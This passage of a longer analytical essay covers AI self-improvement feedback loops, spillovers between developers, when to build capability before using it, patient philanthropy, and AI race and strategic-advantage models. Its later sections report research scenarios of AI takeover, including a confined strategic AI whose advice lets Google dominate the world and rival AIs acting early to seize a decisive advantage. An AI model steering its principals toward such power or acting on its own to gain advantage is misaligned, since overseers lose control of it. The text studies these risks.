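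These lags also provide a rough check on whether only the leaders have sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If open-weight developers had been three months behind then, their average up to that point, and had continued at their old pace, they would have been about eight months behind by December 2026. Raschka puts the best of them three months behind. The comparison mixes different indexes, and METR's estimate includes unreleased models, so the gap may have widened in ways that public evidence doesn't show. But the public evidence suggests that the followers sped up too, because they copied the leaders, bought more computing power or had feedback loops of their own.

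### A field that improves together

If gains spread this easily, the feedback loop may run across the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its reproduction number, R, to several organisations that learn from one another. Each organisation's internal strength is its own R, and each transfer between organisations also has a strength.

Take two organisations, A and B, with an internal strength of 0.7 each. An extra improvement at either one would fade if it were alone. Now suppose that 0.4 of each improvement also reaches the other organisation, measured on the same scale. If both improve by 1%, each gets 0.7% from its own loop in the next round and 0.4% from the other's, which makes 1.1%. The pair therefore has an R of 1.1, and improvements grow as they pass back and forth, although neither organisation could sustain this alone. (The paper calls the combined figure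 the spectral radius of the matrix that lists all the internal strengths and transfers.)

The next table follows a single extra improvement of 1% at A. It counts in rounds, which simplifies the paper's continuous model.

| Round | Effect at A | Effect at B | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.40% | 1.10% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.56% | 1.21% | 0.09% |
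| 3 | 0.68% | 0.65% | 1.33% | 0.03% |

Each round, the total grows by 10% and A's lead shrinks by 70%. If A and B had shared nothing, A would have only 0.34% left in round 3, but B would have nothing. Sharing doubles A's gain but removes almost all of its lead.

Transfer has to go both ways. For two organisations with the same internal strength, the combined R is that strength plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If A still receives 0.4 but passes on only 0.1, the combined R is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and improvements fade again. With more organisations, much weaker transfers are enough. If ten organisations each have an internal strength of 0.7, each needs to pass only about 0.034 to each of the others to bring the combined R above 1.

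The paper also simulates a field of closed laboratories, which have strong internal loops but share little, and an open field, whose members share a great deal but are each below the threshold alone. The open field gets halfway to the limit of the current approach in 9.8 years, slightly sooner than the closed laboratories' 10.4, and four-fifths of the way in 12.6 years instead of 16.5, despite having 20% less research effort and a longer delay before improvements feed back. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how strongly real developers' improvements help their rivals, so we can't tell from the simulation which kind of field we have.

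The engineer Eric Drexler had described something similar in words. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI will automate more and more of the tasks that make up AI research, which could lead to recursive improvement "in distributed systems". He contrasts this with the older idea of a single agent that rewrites itself. He describes AI as a growing range of services that perform different tasks, including developing new services, so the technology as a whole can improve faster without any individual system improving itself. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that developers would "pounce" on any advance in learning techniques and build it into more services.

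That would explain how narrow tools could produce strong feedback without giving anyone a lasting lead. But one company can own services that are spread over many systems. A developer with thousands of specialised agents in its own data centres would fit Drexler's description, and it might keep all the gains to itself. Language models have also made AI less dispersed than he expected, because the same general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and only a few companies can afford to train the best ones. Whether gains spread depends more on who owns the systems and what those owners share than on how many systems there are.

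### What a six-month lead is worth

The case for a lasting lead relies on advantages that rivals can't copy quickly. Secrecy helps as long as staff stay and customers can't see the model. Exclusive data can protect an organisation for years, as it has Mobileye, but usually only in one line of work.

Computing power is more widely useful, and it is what Yudkowsky calls rival, meaning that two developers can't use the same chip at the same time, as they could a method. A developer with slightly better methods can attract more revenue and investment, order chips before its competitors and turn a short lead into a longer one. But it has to keep buying. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer that owns a fifth of it and then stops buying will own 6% a year later.

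A short lead may be enough if progress is fast. The value of six months depends on how much changes in that time:

- At 10% growth a year, the leader's tools are about 5% better than those of a rival six months behind.
- If capability triples every year, they are 1.7 times as good.
- If it grows tenfold every year, they are 3.2 times as good.

For AI agents, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can complete has doubled every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. With a six-month lag, the ratio would be 2.1. Mozilla finds a faster doubling time for open models, 3.9 months, which would let them catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because Epoch AI's measurements show an average gap of three or four months since 2023.

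A difference in capability may also matter less to customers than the ratio suggests. Mozilla says that either kind of model can do tasks that take under eight hours. A laboratory whose longest task for an AI takes two hours would gain little from the leader's model, even if that model could work for twice as long.

How the value of a fixed lead changes depends on whether growth is slowing or accelerating. The next table uses the growth equation from earlier, with one period equal to a year and a follower that stays six months behind. Each figure is the leader's technology level divided by the follower's.

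| Year | Slowing growth (total elasticity 0.5) | Steady growth (1) | Accelerating growth (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

With slowing growth, the leader is still six months ahead in year 4, but the difference in technology would be barely noticeable. With accelerating growth, a rival six months behind has technology less than a seventh as advanced as the leader's. The third and fourth premises are therefore connected, because an organisation whose gains accelerate can get a large advantage without getting further ahead in time. We can't yet tell from the estimates of total elasticity which column applies to AI developers. The table also assumes that the follower stays six months behind, but a bigger gap gives the follower more to copy and a stronger incentive to copy it.

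### Larger profits, lasting leads and dominance

A company can earn far more than its rivals with a technical lead of less than a year. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Yet Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at only about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined. Differences in prices, customers and access to chips probably explain part of this gap, and revenue isn't the same as profit.

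A lasting lead means staying ahead for years while others try to catch up. The United States has had one in AI models, since every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 onwards came from an American developer. No single developer has, because they keep overtaking one another. For the director, a lasting lead might mean spending five years with the best tools for reading microscope images of malaria parasites, thanks to an archive that no other laboratory has. That would satisfy the fourth premise for many purposes and is much more realistic than being five years ahead in AI generally.

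Dominance, which was UberTool's goal, is far harder than keeping a lead, because a dominant organisation has to outdo everyone else combined, not only its nearest rival. Yudkowsky's example of a lasting lead without dominance is the investor Warren Buffett, whose returns beat the wider economy's for decades.

Suppose one developer owns a fifth of the world's AI computing power. If its methods get twice as much work out of each chip as everyone else's, it does a third of the world's AI work. With the 7.6-fold advantage from year 4 of accelerating growth, it does about two-thirds. Acceleration could therefore give an already strong developer a majority of all AI work while its rivals remained only six months behind.

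Even a lead in a powerful technology would not give an organisation control over everything else. Yudkowsky discusses an extreme case in which a hundred groups race to build microscopic factories that copy themselves, and one succeeds a week before the others. By one calculation, some machines of this kind could spread over the whole Earth in two days. He still thought a week might be far too short, because the group would also have to design weapons or some other means of governing. Its factory might also make 99% of itself but need one last expensive computer chip from someone else. An AI developer whose agents did all of its research would be similarly dependent while other companies made its chips.

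## How long to build capability before using it

The fifth premise, that building capability serves the organisation's aims better than pursuing them directly now, can't stay true for ever, because an organisation that only builds capability never achieves its aims. Leaving aside any harm that growing more capable might do, the director has to decide when to switch from building capability to using it.

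In the simplest model, everyone builds tools for s years and then everyone does research until the horizon, T. The horizon might be the end of a grant or the date when someone else's vaccine will make the work unnecessary. Capability starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g while people build:

total output = (T − s) × exp(gs)

The second part, exp(gs), is the level of capability after s years of continuous compounding. If g is 30%, capability is 35% higher after one year, rather than 30%, because gains made in January already help in February.

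Suppose g is 30% and five years remain. Another month of building gives up a month of output but makes the remaining 60 months or so about 2.5% more productive, which adds about a month and a half of output. With two years left, it adds only 0.6 of a month. The loss and gain are equal when g times the remaining years equals 1, so the organisation should switch from building capability to using it when 1/g years remain, at T − 1/g. With a ten-year horizon, that is after 6.7 years.

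| Switch after | Years of research | Capability | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 years | 8 | 1.8 | 14.6 |
| 4 years | 6 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| 6.7 years | 3.3 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
| 8 years | 2 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 9.5 years | 0.5 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

Switching at the best time produces about 2.5 times as much research as starting it at once. At a growth rate (g) of 8% a year, 1/g is 12.5 years, which is longer than the horizon (T), so the organisation should start research at once. Building capability first produces more research only if g is greater than 1/T, which is 10% a year for a ten-year horizon and 50% a year for a two-year grant.

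The exact date matters less than avoiding a long delay. Switching three years too early still produces 19 units, while switching three years too late produces 6. A director unsure of the best date should therefore lean towards an earlier one.

Results can also lose value by arriving late. People die of malaria while they wait for a vaccine, and the organisation might close before it has used its tools. If results lose 10% of their value each year, the best time to switch is after about six years instead of 6.7, and building first is worth 1.7 times as much as starting at once. (With a yearly discount d and growth rate g, the time to leave for research is −ln(1 − d/g)/d.) If the discount is as large as the growth rate, building first is never better than starting at once.

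### When growth slows down

Ten toolmakers, or even a hundred, would find it hard to sustain 30% annual growth for almost seven years. When growth varies, the organisation should switch from building capability to using it once its current growth rate falls to one divided by the years left. All the growth patterns in the next table start at about 30% a year and have a ten-year horizon. The first three use the growth equation from earlier, and the last is calculated in whole years.

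| How capability grows | Best time to switch | Output compared with starting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (total elasticity 1.2) | 8.3 years | 5.3 times |
| Steady (1) | 6.7 years | 2.5 times |
| Slowing (0.5) | 4.4 years | 1.5 times |
| Each gain half the last (k = 0.5) | 1 year | 1.2 times |

A director who expects steady growth but gets gains that halve each year would switch after 6.7 years and produce only about half as much as an organisation that had never built any tools. The first year looks almost the same in every row, so the director can't choose a date at the start and stick to it.

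The model also assumes that all staff switch to toolmaking at once, which makes sense only if the hundredth toolmaker is as useful as the first. Suppose instead that it takes four times as many toolmakers to double the growth rate, and that all 100 staff together could achieve 10% a year. Moving all of them for the first year loses a year of output and adds 10% to each of the next nine, or 0.9 years' worth, so the organisation ends up behind. It comes out ahead if it moves only 25, because it loses a quarter of a year's output and gains 5% in each of the next nine, or 0.45 years' worth.

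The best plan under these assumptions is to start with 30 toolmakers and move them back gradually, leaving 18 after two years, seven after five and one after eight. Total output is only 9% higher than with no toolmakers. When returns fall, a mixed plan beats both extremes, but there is less to gain from getting the mix right.

### Build a tool or wait for one

The discussion so far has assumed that capability grows only when someone in the organisation works on it. If an organisation rents its models, much of the growth happens even if nobody there works on it. Astronomers noticed the same effect with computers. Gottbrath and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months and asked when it is better to do nothing at first and buy a faster machine later.

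Their threshold is 1/g again, which here is 26 months. If a calculation would take 60 months on today's computer, the astronomers should wait 22 months before starting it. It then takes 26 months on the new machine, so they finish a year sooner than if they had started at once. They can also do something else during the 22 months, whereas the director's toolmakers have to work to produce their growth.

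AI prices have fallen much faster than that. If Newman is right that the price of a given amount of AI work drops tenfold each year, the threshold is about five months. This applies only to work limited by the cost of running AI. A project that must wait three years for a vaccine trial gains nothing from cheaper AI.

Waiting looks even better when someone else is building the same tool. Suppose a team spends six months building a tool that makes it 30% more productive, and six months after it finishes, a company starts selling an equally good one. The team gave up 0.5 team-years of work and got back 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 team-years. To break even, it would have needed 20 months of use before the company's version went on sale.

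The answer depends on how many people use the tool. The director's ten toolmakers give up five person-years by spending half a year on it. If all 100 staff then use it for half a year, they gain 15 person-years. With fewer than about 33 users, the same tool would take more time to build than it saved.

Size therefore affects whether an organisation should spend spare money on productivity or on growing. If the director can pay for five extra person-years of work, spending them on research adds five person-years of research in an organisation of any size. Spending them on a tool that makes everyone 4% more productive for two years adds eight person-years if 100 people use it, but only 1.6 if 20 do. A small organisation should usually grow first. UberTool instead planned to work on its own productivity while it was still too small to benefit much.

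There are exceptions. An organisation that has already won most of its market, or hired most of the people who know its subject, gets less from growing further. An organisation that works in an unusual way may find large improvements that nobody else has looked for. The director has good reason to build the program that reads the laboratory's 20 years of experiments, because no company will sell it, whereas a program that summarises papers will probably be on sale before the ten have finished testing theirs.

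A tool can be worth building even if it soon becomes outdated, as long as it is needed in the meantime. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a research group that built its own parallel computer to study stars. Shortly after the group finished, processors were four times as fast, and a new machine could have done the same work with only 16. But by then the group's computer had made the research feasible.

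### Why urgent work crowds out improvement

Most organisations seem more likely to build too little capability than too much. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on a decade of research into why companies so rarely benefit from improvement programmes that work well elsewhere, including more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications.

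In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how long people work and how capable the process is. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, and neglect slowly erodes it. When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work harder. Staff first give up their breaks, then skip maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises at once, because capability takes months to decay. Once it decays, output falls short again and managers apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

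People in the trap tend to draw the wrong lesson. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two of those hours by shortening breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours, overestimates the effect of pressure threefold, and concludes that the workers had been slacking.

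Toolmaking is easy to skip in the same way. One company wanted its engineers to save their designs and software in a library for others to reuse. Each engineer could finish her own project sooner by not writing anything up, so the library never became useful. At another company, an engineer approved of a new development process but never had time to follow it: "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it."

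Escaping the trap makes things worse at first. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet they ran 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them, and prevention meant stopping machines that still worked. Du Pont used a role-playing game to teach its staff about this problem. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that took part and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants.

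A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane. When they did it, the work took two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year.

These results are impressive, but the plants weren't chosen at random, and people at those that joined may have been keener to improve. BP also announced during the programme that it would close the Lima refinery, which gave the remaining staff a strong reason to make the programme succeed. And fixing a problem that people have known how to solve for eight years clears a backlog, so the gain may be one-off. The trap probably exists well beyond factories. *The Capability Trap* applies the idea to a bridge collapse in Minneapolis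 and to American health care.

The successful companies often set aside the time that improvements had saved and spent it on further improvement, and the director could do the same. If AI saves each researcher half a day a week and the funder responds by asking for that much more research, none of the gain goes back into tools. Ten people whose only job is toolmaking protect some of that time, which is a reason to have them even when every deadline seems more urgent.

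Capability can also erode after the switch. If it fell by 10% a year once everyone went back to research, the best possible total in the ten-year example would drop from 24.6 to 21.2. The organisation should therefore keep someone to maintain the tools for as long as it uses them.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

Improving existing tools can crowd out useful exploration. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does. Toolmaking can be either. Making the image reader 2% more accurate is exploitation, and finding out whether the laboratory could do without microscope images is exploration.

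March argues that organisations drift towards exploiting familiar methods rather than exploring new ones, because the results come sooner and are more certain. Each improvement in a familiar method also makes unfamiliar ones look worse, so a team that has become good at an inferior method can get stuck with it. An organisation that explores all the time also does badly, because it spends its resources on experiments and never gets good enough at anything to benefit from them.

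He illustrates part of this with a simulation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 facts. People gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, and the organisation updates those beliefs by copying the people who currently know more than it does. If everyone adopts the official view quickly, they soon agree, and the organisation can't learn any more from them. It ends up knowing more when people are slow to conform, and a mix of fast and slow learners does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, while the fast ones benefit from it sooner.

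If all 90 researchers switch to the new image reader in its first week, nobody will still be using the old method and able to notice what it did better. Letting a few keep their own methods reduces output somewhat now, but it protects the director from spending years on the wrong tool. The switching model can't represent that mistake because it treats capability as a single number, equally useful for every aim.

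### Giving now or giving later

Donors face the same choice with money, which they can give away now or invest so they can give more later. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, the economist Trammell (2018) argues that a donor who expects to learn nothing new should compare the return on investment with the rate at which doing good gets more expensive. (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or how much people prefer a benefit just because it comes sooner.) Trammell thought that for most donors who want to do as much good as possible, the chance to learn where to give should outweigh everything else.

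An example in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) shows how sensitive this comparison is to the future cost of saving a life. A donor with $10 billion could save about 1.8 million lives now at $5,500 each. Invested at 7% a year for a century, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the donor could save only about 1.2 million. The cost of saving a life would have grown by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the money. If the cost reached only half that level, $3.75 million, waiting would save 2.3 million lives.

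Bouchard also argued that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Trammell replied that this preference is the reason to wait, because people often want benefits sooner than is best for themselves and their descendants taken together. A donor who cares equally about all of them should therefore be more patient than the recipients would like. He added that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better, until patient donors control a large share of the funding, and doesn't favour waiting 100 years in particular.

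The argument about costs applies directly to the director, because others may have made the easiest discoveries about malaria in ten years. The argument about recipients applies less well, because a family can put a cash gift in the bank but can't invest in a laboratory's software. The director still has to justify making patients wait for research that could start today.

Different organisations can also specialise. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models several funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. If other laboratories are already testing vaccines, the director has a better case for building tools that they will all use.

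In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should save most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers would let organisations expand without the usual difficulty of hiring.

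Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, and donors who are waiting to sell AI shares then give a trillion dollars a year, the same donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total. Manifund would spend 30–50% before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% MacAskill suggested in a draft.

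This objection is convincing if good opportunities are scarce and donors compete to fund them, but weaker if a trillion dollars can buy a thousand times as much useful work as a billion. Manifund also argues that new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors need practice. MacAskill shares this worry, because extra AI labour may not speed up learning that depends on trying things in the real world.

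### When nobody knows the horizon

Both sides of that argument, and the director, need to know roughly how long they have. Uncertainty about this can completely change the best plan. Suppose the grant is equally likely to last four years or 16. With steady growth of 30%, switching from building capability to using it after 12.7 years gives the highest average output, but also a 50% chance of producing nothing. If each gain is half the last, the best plan is to switch after one year, and the organisation produces something either way.

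*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) applied this kind of reasoning to work on preventing human extinction. Ord called the difficulty of seeing far ahead "nearsightedness". Research on a distant danger may turn out to address the wrong problem, or later researchers may have tools that make the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He argued that early work should mostly go into choosing a direction, improving skills and attracting people, with some research to guide those choices.

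Ord based this on surveys that put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. With a horizon of 30 years and growth of 10% a year, an organisation should switch after 20 years, in 2034. If the true horizon was 15 years, it should have switched in 2019. The difference matters because by August 2026 Manifund was arguing about how much to spend before 2030. Yet one reader who returned to Ord's essay in January 2026 thought the field had still spent too little on growth, because it lacked the talent and influence its problems required.

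Two later models address the uncertainty directly, but they deal with money instead of staff. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending nothing on safety research while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then about 3% of the money a year as the expected date approaches. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommends much more, from 5% to 35% a year. Its highest figure is for a case where AGI arrives around 2030 and safety is hard to achieve, and one of its lowest is for AGI around 2050.

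In their model, spending too much in one year is wasteful, while research loses relevance and influence gets more expensive as competitors arrive. These assumptions favour spreading the money out. They find that committing everything to a long horizon is only occasionally best. In most cases, their best schedule is only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone. The inputs are guesses, but a simple mixed plan seems to lose little compared with the optimal one.

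A field can prepare for both short and long horizons more easily than one laboratory can. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work among themselves than for any one person's choice. Some preparation has to begin early even if most people expect a short horizon, because not all long-term work can be postponed without loss, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out. For example, an archive covering ten years of experiments has to be started ten years before it is needed.

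### Organisations that only build capacity

Without a time horizon, the switching model can postpone research forever. If capability grows by 30% a year and results lose 10% of their value each year, another year of building always looks worthwhile. In practice growth slows, so research eventually becomes the better choice. But people inside an organisation may not notice the slowdown, and the argument for one more year of building is as persuasive in year 12 as it was in year two.

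Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, worried that effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, could keep building capability without using it. Persuading two people to donate does more good than donating alone, and training ten people to persuade others may do more still. Wildeford once joked about a student society called Club Club, whose only purpose was to recruit more members.

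Long chains of steps, such as building tools that build tools for building tools, also fail easily. Wildeford describes a plan to pay someone to find mentors, who would advise student groups, whose members would later give to charity. If a plan has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works only 33% of the time, so when it does work it has to do three times as much good as direct work to match it.

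Wildeford quotes Jeff Kaufman, who doubted that a movement optimised for growth could ever turn into one optimised for helping people. Kaufman divided his own efforts equally between the two, and Wildeford aimed to do the same with his donations. The equal split is a rule of thumb, and Wildeford didn't know whether 50% was right. But Kaufman's objection is strong, because the switching model assumes that all the capability an organisation builds is useful for its aims.

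In the ten-year example, building first produced 2.5 times as much as starting at once. The advantage would disappear if less than about 31% of the new capability proved useful for research. A laboratory that had hired programmers for six years, promoted the best toolmakers and let its bench skills lapse could fall below that share. Engelbart's laboratory had a similar problem when it had to serve outside users after years of building for itself.

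Stefan Schubert disagreed with Wildeford about which mistake to worry about, replying that people are usually biased against indirect work because its effects are harder to see. He pointed out that most people once produced food directly, and that progress came as more of them worked on better ways to produce it. He wrote that everyone agrees growth has to stop at some point, and that the real question is how to divide the effort now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, also takes it as obvious that building a movement can't always be better than direct work, but finds the two hard to compare.

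Direct work can also be the best way to build capacity. Wildeford gives the example of GiveWell, a charity recommender that spent little on marketing and attracted many donors, including a large foundation, mainly by doing good research. The director's toolmakers would likewise learn more from one malaria study that used their tools from start to finish than from another year of their own tests.

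### Signs that it is time to stop

The director only needs to check each year whether the last round of tools added at least as much research as was lost building them, not estimate g for the next decade. With four years left, the ten toolmakers have to make the other 90 researchers about 2.8% more productive in each of those years to make up for their own lost research (10 ÷ (90 × 4)). With one year left, they need an 11% gain.

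A falling gain per round is the clearest warning. Suppose the tools add 20% in the first year, 8% in the second and 3.2% in the third. If k stays at 0.4, the fourth year will add about 1.3%, which is worthwhile only if the organisation has almost nine years left. Otherwise most of the ten should go back to research, leaving one or two to maintain what they built. The director should measure these gains with the underlying model held fixed, or a better rented model will hide the decline.

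Rising upkeep can also use up the return. If the toolmakers spend seven months of the year repairing old tools after each change of model, they have only five months to build new ones. Retiring some tools may then be better than moving another five people from research to toolmaking. If products keep matching the team's tools within a few months, the team has a reason to wait for the next product instead of building its own version.

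The hardest case to recognise is a team whose tools help only tool builders, because its own work may be getting faster every month and it can show the director real progress. The director should ask the 90 researchers what they have finished with the new tools that they couldn't have finished before. If they can't name anything after two years, the director could move five of the toolmakers to malaria work for the next three months and see whether anyone outside the team misses them.

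## When growing more capable conflicts with other aims

Moving the toolmakers back to research on time won't help if making the tools has already damaged something the organisation cares about. Suppose the director keeps the new tools secret to protect the laboratory's lead. A rival laboratory that has been sharing its blood samples may then stop. If those samples supported a tenth of the research, output would fall from 108 units to about 97, which is less than the laboratory produced before anyone made tools.

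Some damage is permanent. If the director cuts the time spent checking each tool from three months to three weeks, a faulty one may corrupt patient records and lose the laboratory its hospitals' trust. If a drug company pays for the toolmaking in return for exclusive rights to the results, the vaccine may never reach the people the organisation exists to help.

The switching model can include a risk of this kind. Suppose each year of building carries a 10% risk of making all later research worthless. With 30% growth and a ten-year horizon, this risk cancels a third of the growth. The best time to switch moves from 6.7 years to five, and the expected output from building first falls from 2.5 times that of starting research immediately to 1.4 times. With a 20% risk, building first has no advantage. These figures don't include harm to anyone outside the organisation.

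### Getting ahead to make AI safer

Some people want a lead because they care about safety. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers a future in which every AI project carries some risk of destroying humanity or its prospects, because an AI might improve too fast to control. While such projects continue, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially. If each project carries a 2% risk, the chance is 82% after ten projects and 36% after 50. Halving the risk of each project raises the chance after 50 projects to 61%, but it still falls with every further project.

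Dewey therefore looks for ways to end the dangerous period altogether, and finds four that could plausibly work:

- **International coordination:** governments agree on how to control dangerous projects.
- **Sovereign AI:** a superintelligent AI acts independently across the world to end the danger.
- **AI-empowered project:** people stay in charge and use AI to gain the abilities they need to end it.
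- **Another decisive technological advantage:** a different technology provides those abilities.

The AI-empowered project is amplification on the largest possible scale. It resembles UberTool, except that its founders want to end a danger instead of dominating industries. Dewey points out that keeping a powerful AI under control takes work beyond building it, and that many projects may be unable or unwilling to do that work. A careful project therefore has a handicap that UberTool didn't have, because it must do this work and still stay ahead of rivals that skip it.

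How large a lead would be enough depends partly on how "enough" is defined. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk that could kill ten million people or more. This is a lower level than a decisive strategic advantage, which would allow complete world domination.

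Sotala applies both terms to an AI, but they are useful for organisations too. An organisation that seeks a decisive advantage would probably reach a major one first, and might never get further. It would then endanger everyone without being able to stop anyone else's dangerous project. Keeping the AI narrow doesn't rule this out. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter Sotala was summarising, argues that the crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

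In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the researcher Alexey Turchin proposes using narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, then using that advantage to prevent superintelligence. He sees no obvious way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe. A superintelligent guardian could stop others from building one but would be hard to control, so he would give the task to an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower.

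This argument depends on the strongest form of the fourth premise, because the advantage must be over everyone else and last long enough to stop every dangerous project. It also depends on the state using that power only for the intended purpose.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, explain why it may not be enough for a developer to make its own AI safe. A method that does this is a local solution, and it doesn't protect anyone from an unsafe AI built elsewhere. It becomes a global solution only if it spreads, for example through an international agreement, or if the first AI to use it becomes the only global power. A careful developer that accepts this reasoning needs either an agreement or a very large lead over its rivals.

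Turchin and colleagues also suggest that the first concerted effort may be the safest. They consider later nuclear programmes in other countries less careful than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists studied whether an explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. A handful of nuclear programmes is little evidence about AI companies, though, and the Manhattan Project also shows how the purpose of a lead can change.

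### When rivals respond and intentions change

Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its own effort, but nearly everyone else stayed. Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States used it against Japan that August. By then the project had its own momentum, and people in government had other uses for the bomb.

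An AI developer could change in the same way without anyone deciding to abandon its mission. It needs revenue to keep up, so it hires people who are good at earning revenue, and they later help choose its aims. Kaufman raises the same objection to movements optimised for growth, but more is at stake here.

The organisation's own tools might change its direction too. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows a strategic AI's advice about which products to launch. The advice works, so Google becomes more powerful and takes increasingly questionable actions, until it dominates the world. The AI remains confined throughout, but in practice it is in control. A less dramatic version could happen in any organisation, because a manager who rejects an AI's advice after it has been right 50 times in a row risks losing their job.

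Rivals will respond too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build superintelligence risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of the AI. At most one side can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they're right, an American attempt to win could push China into racing.

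Fear of a rival's lead can be dangerous even if the rival isn't ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. States have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The researchers see reasons to doubt that states would do this over AI, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely risky. But there would be less reason for doubt if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

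Competition can also make rivals act too soon. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they had enough time to prepare. Each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, in case the other acts first. Two organisations that distrust each other would have a similar reason to use a system before they had finished testing it.

### A race in which care costs speed

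*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

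Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, which is the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

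se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
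|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

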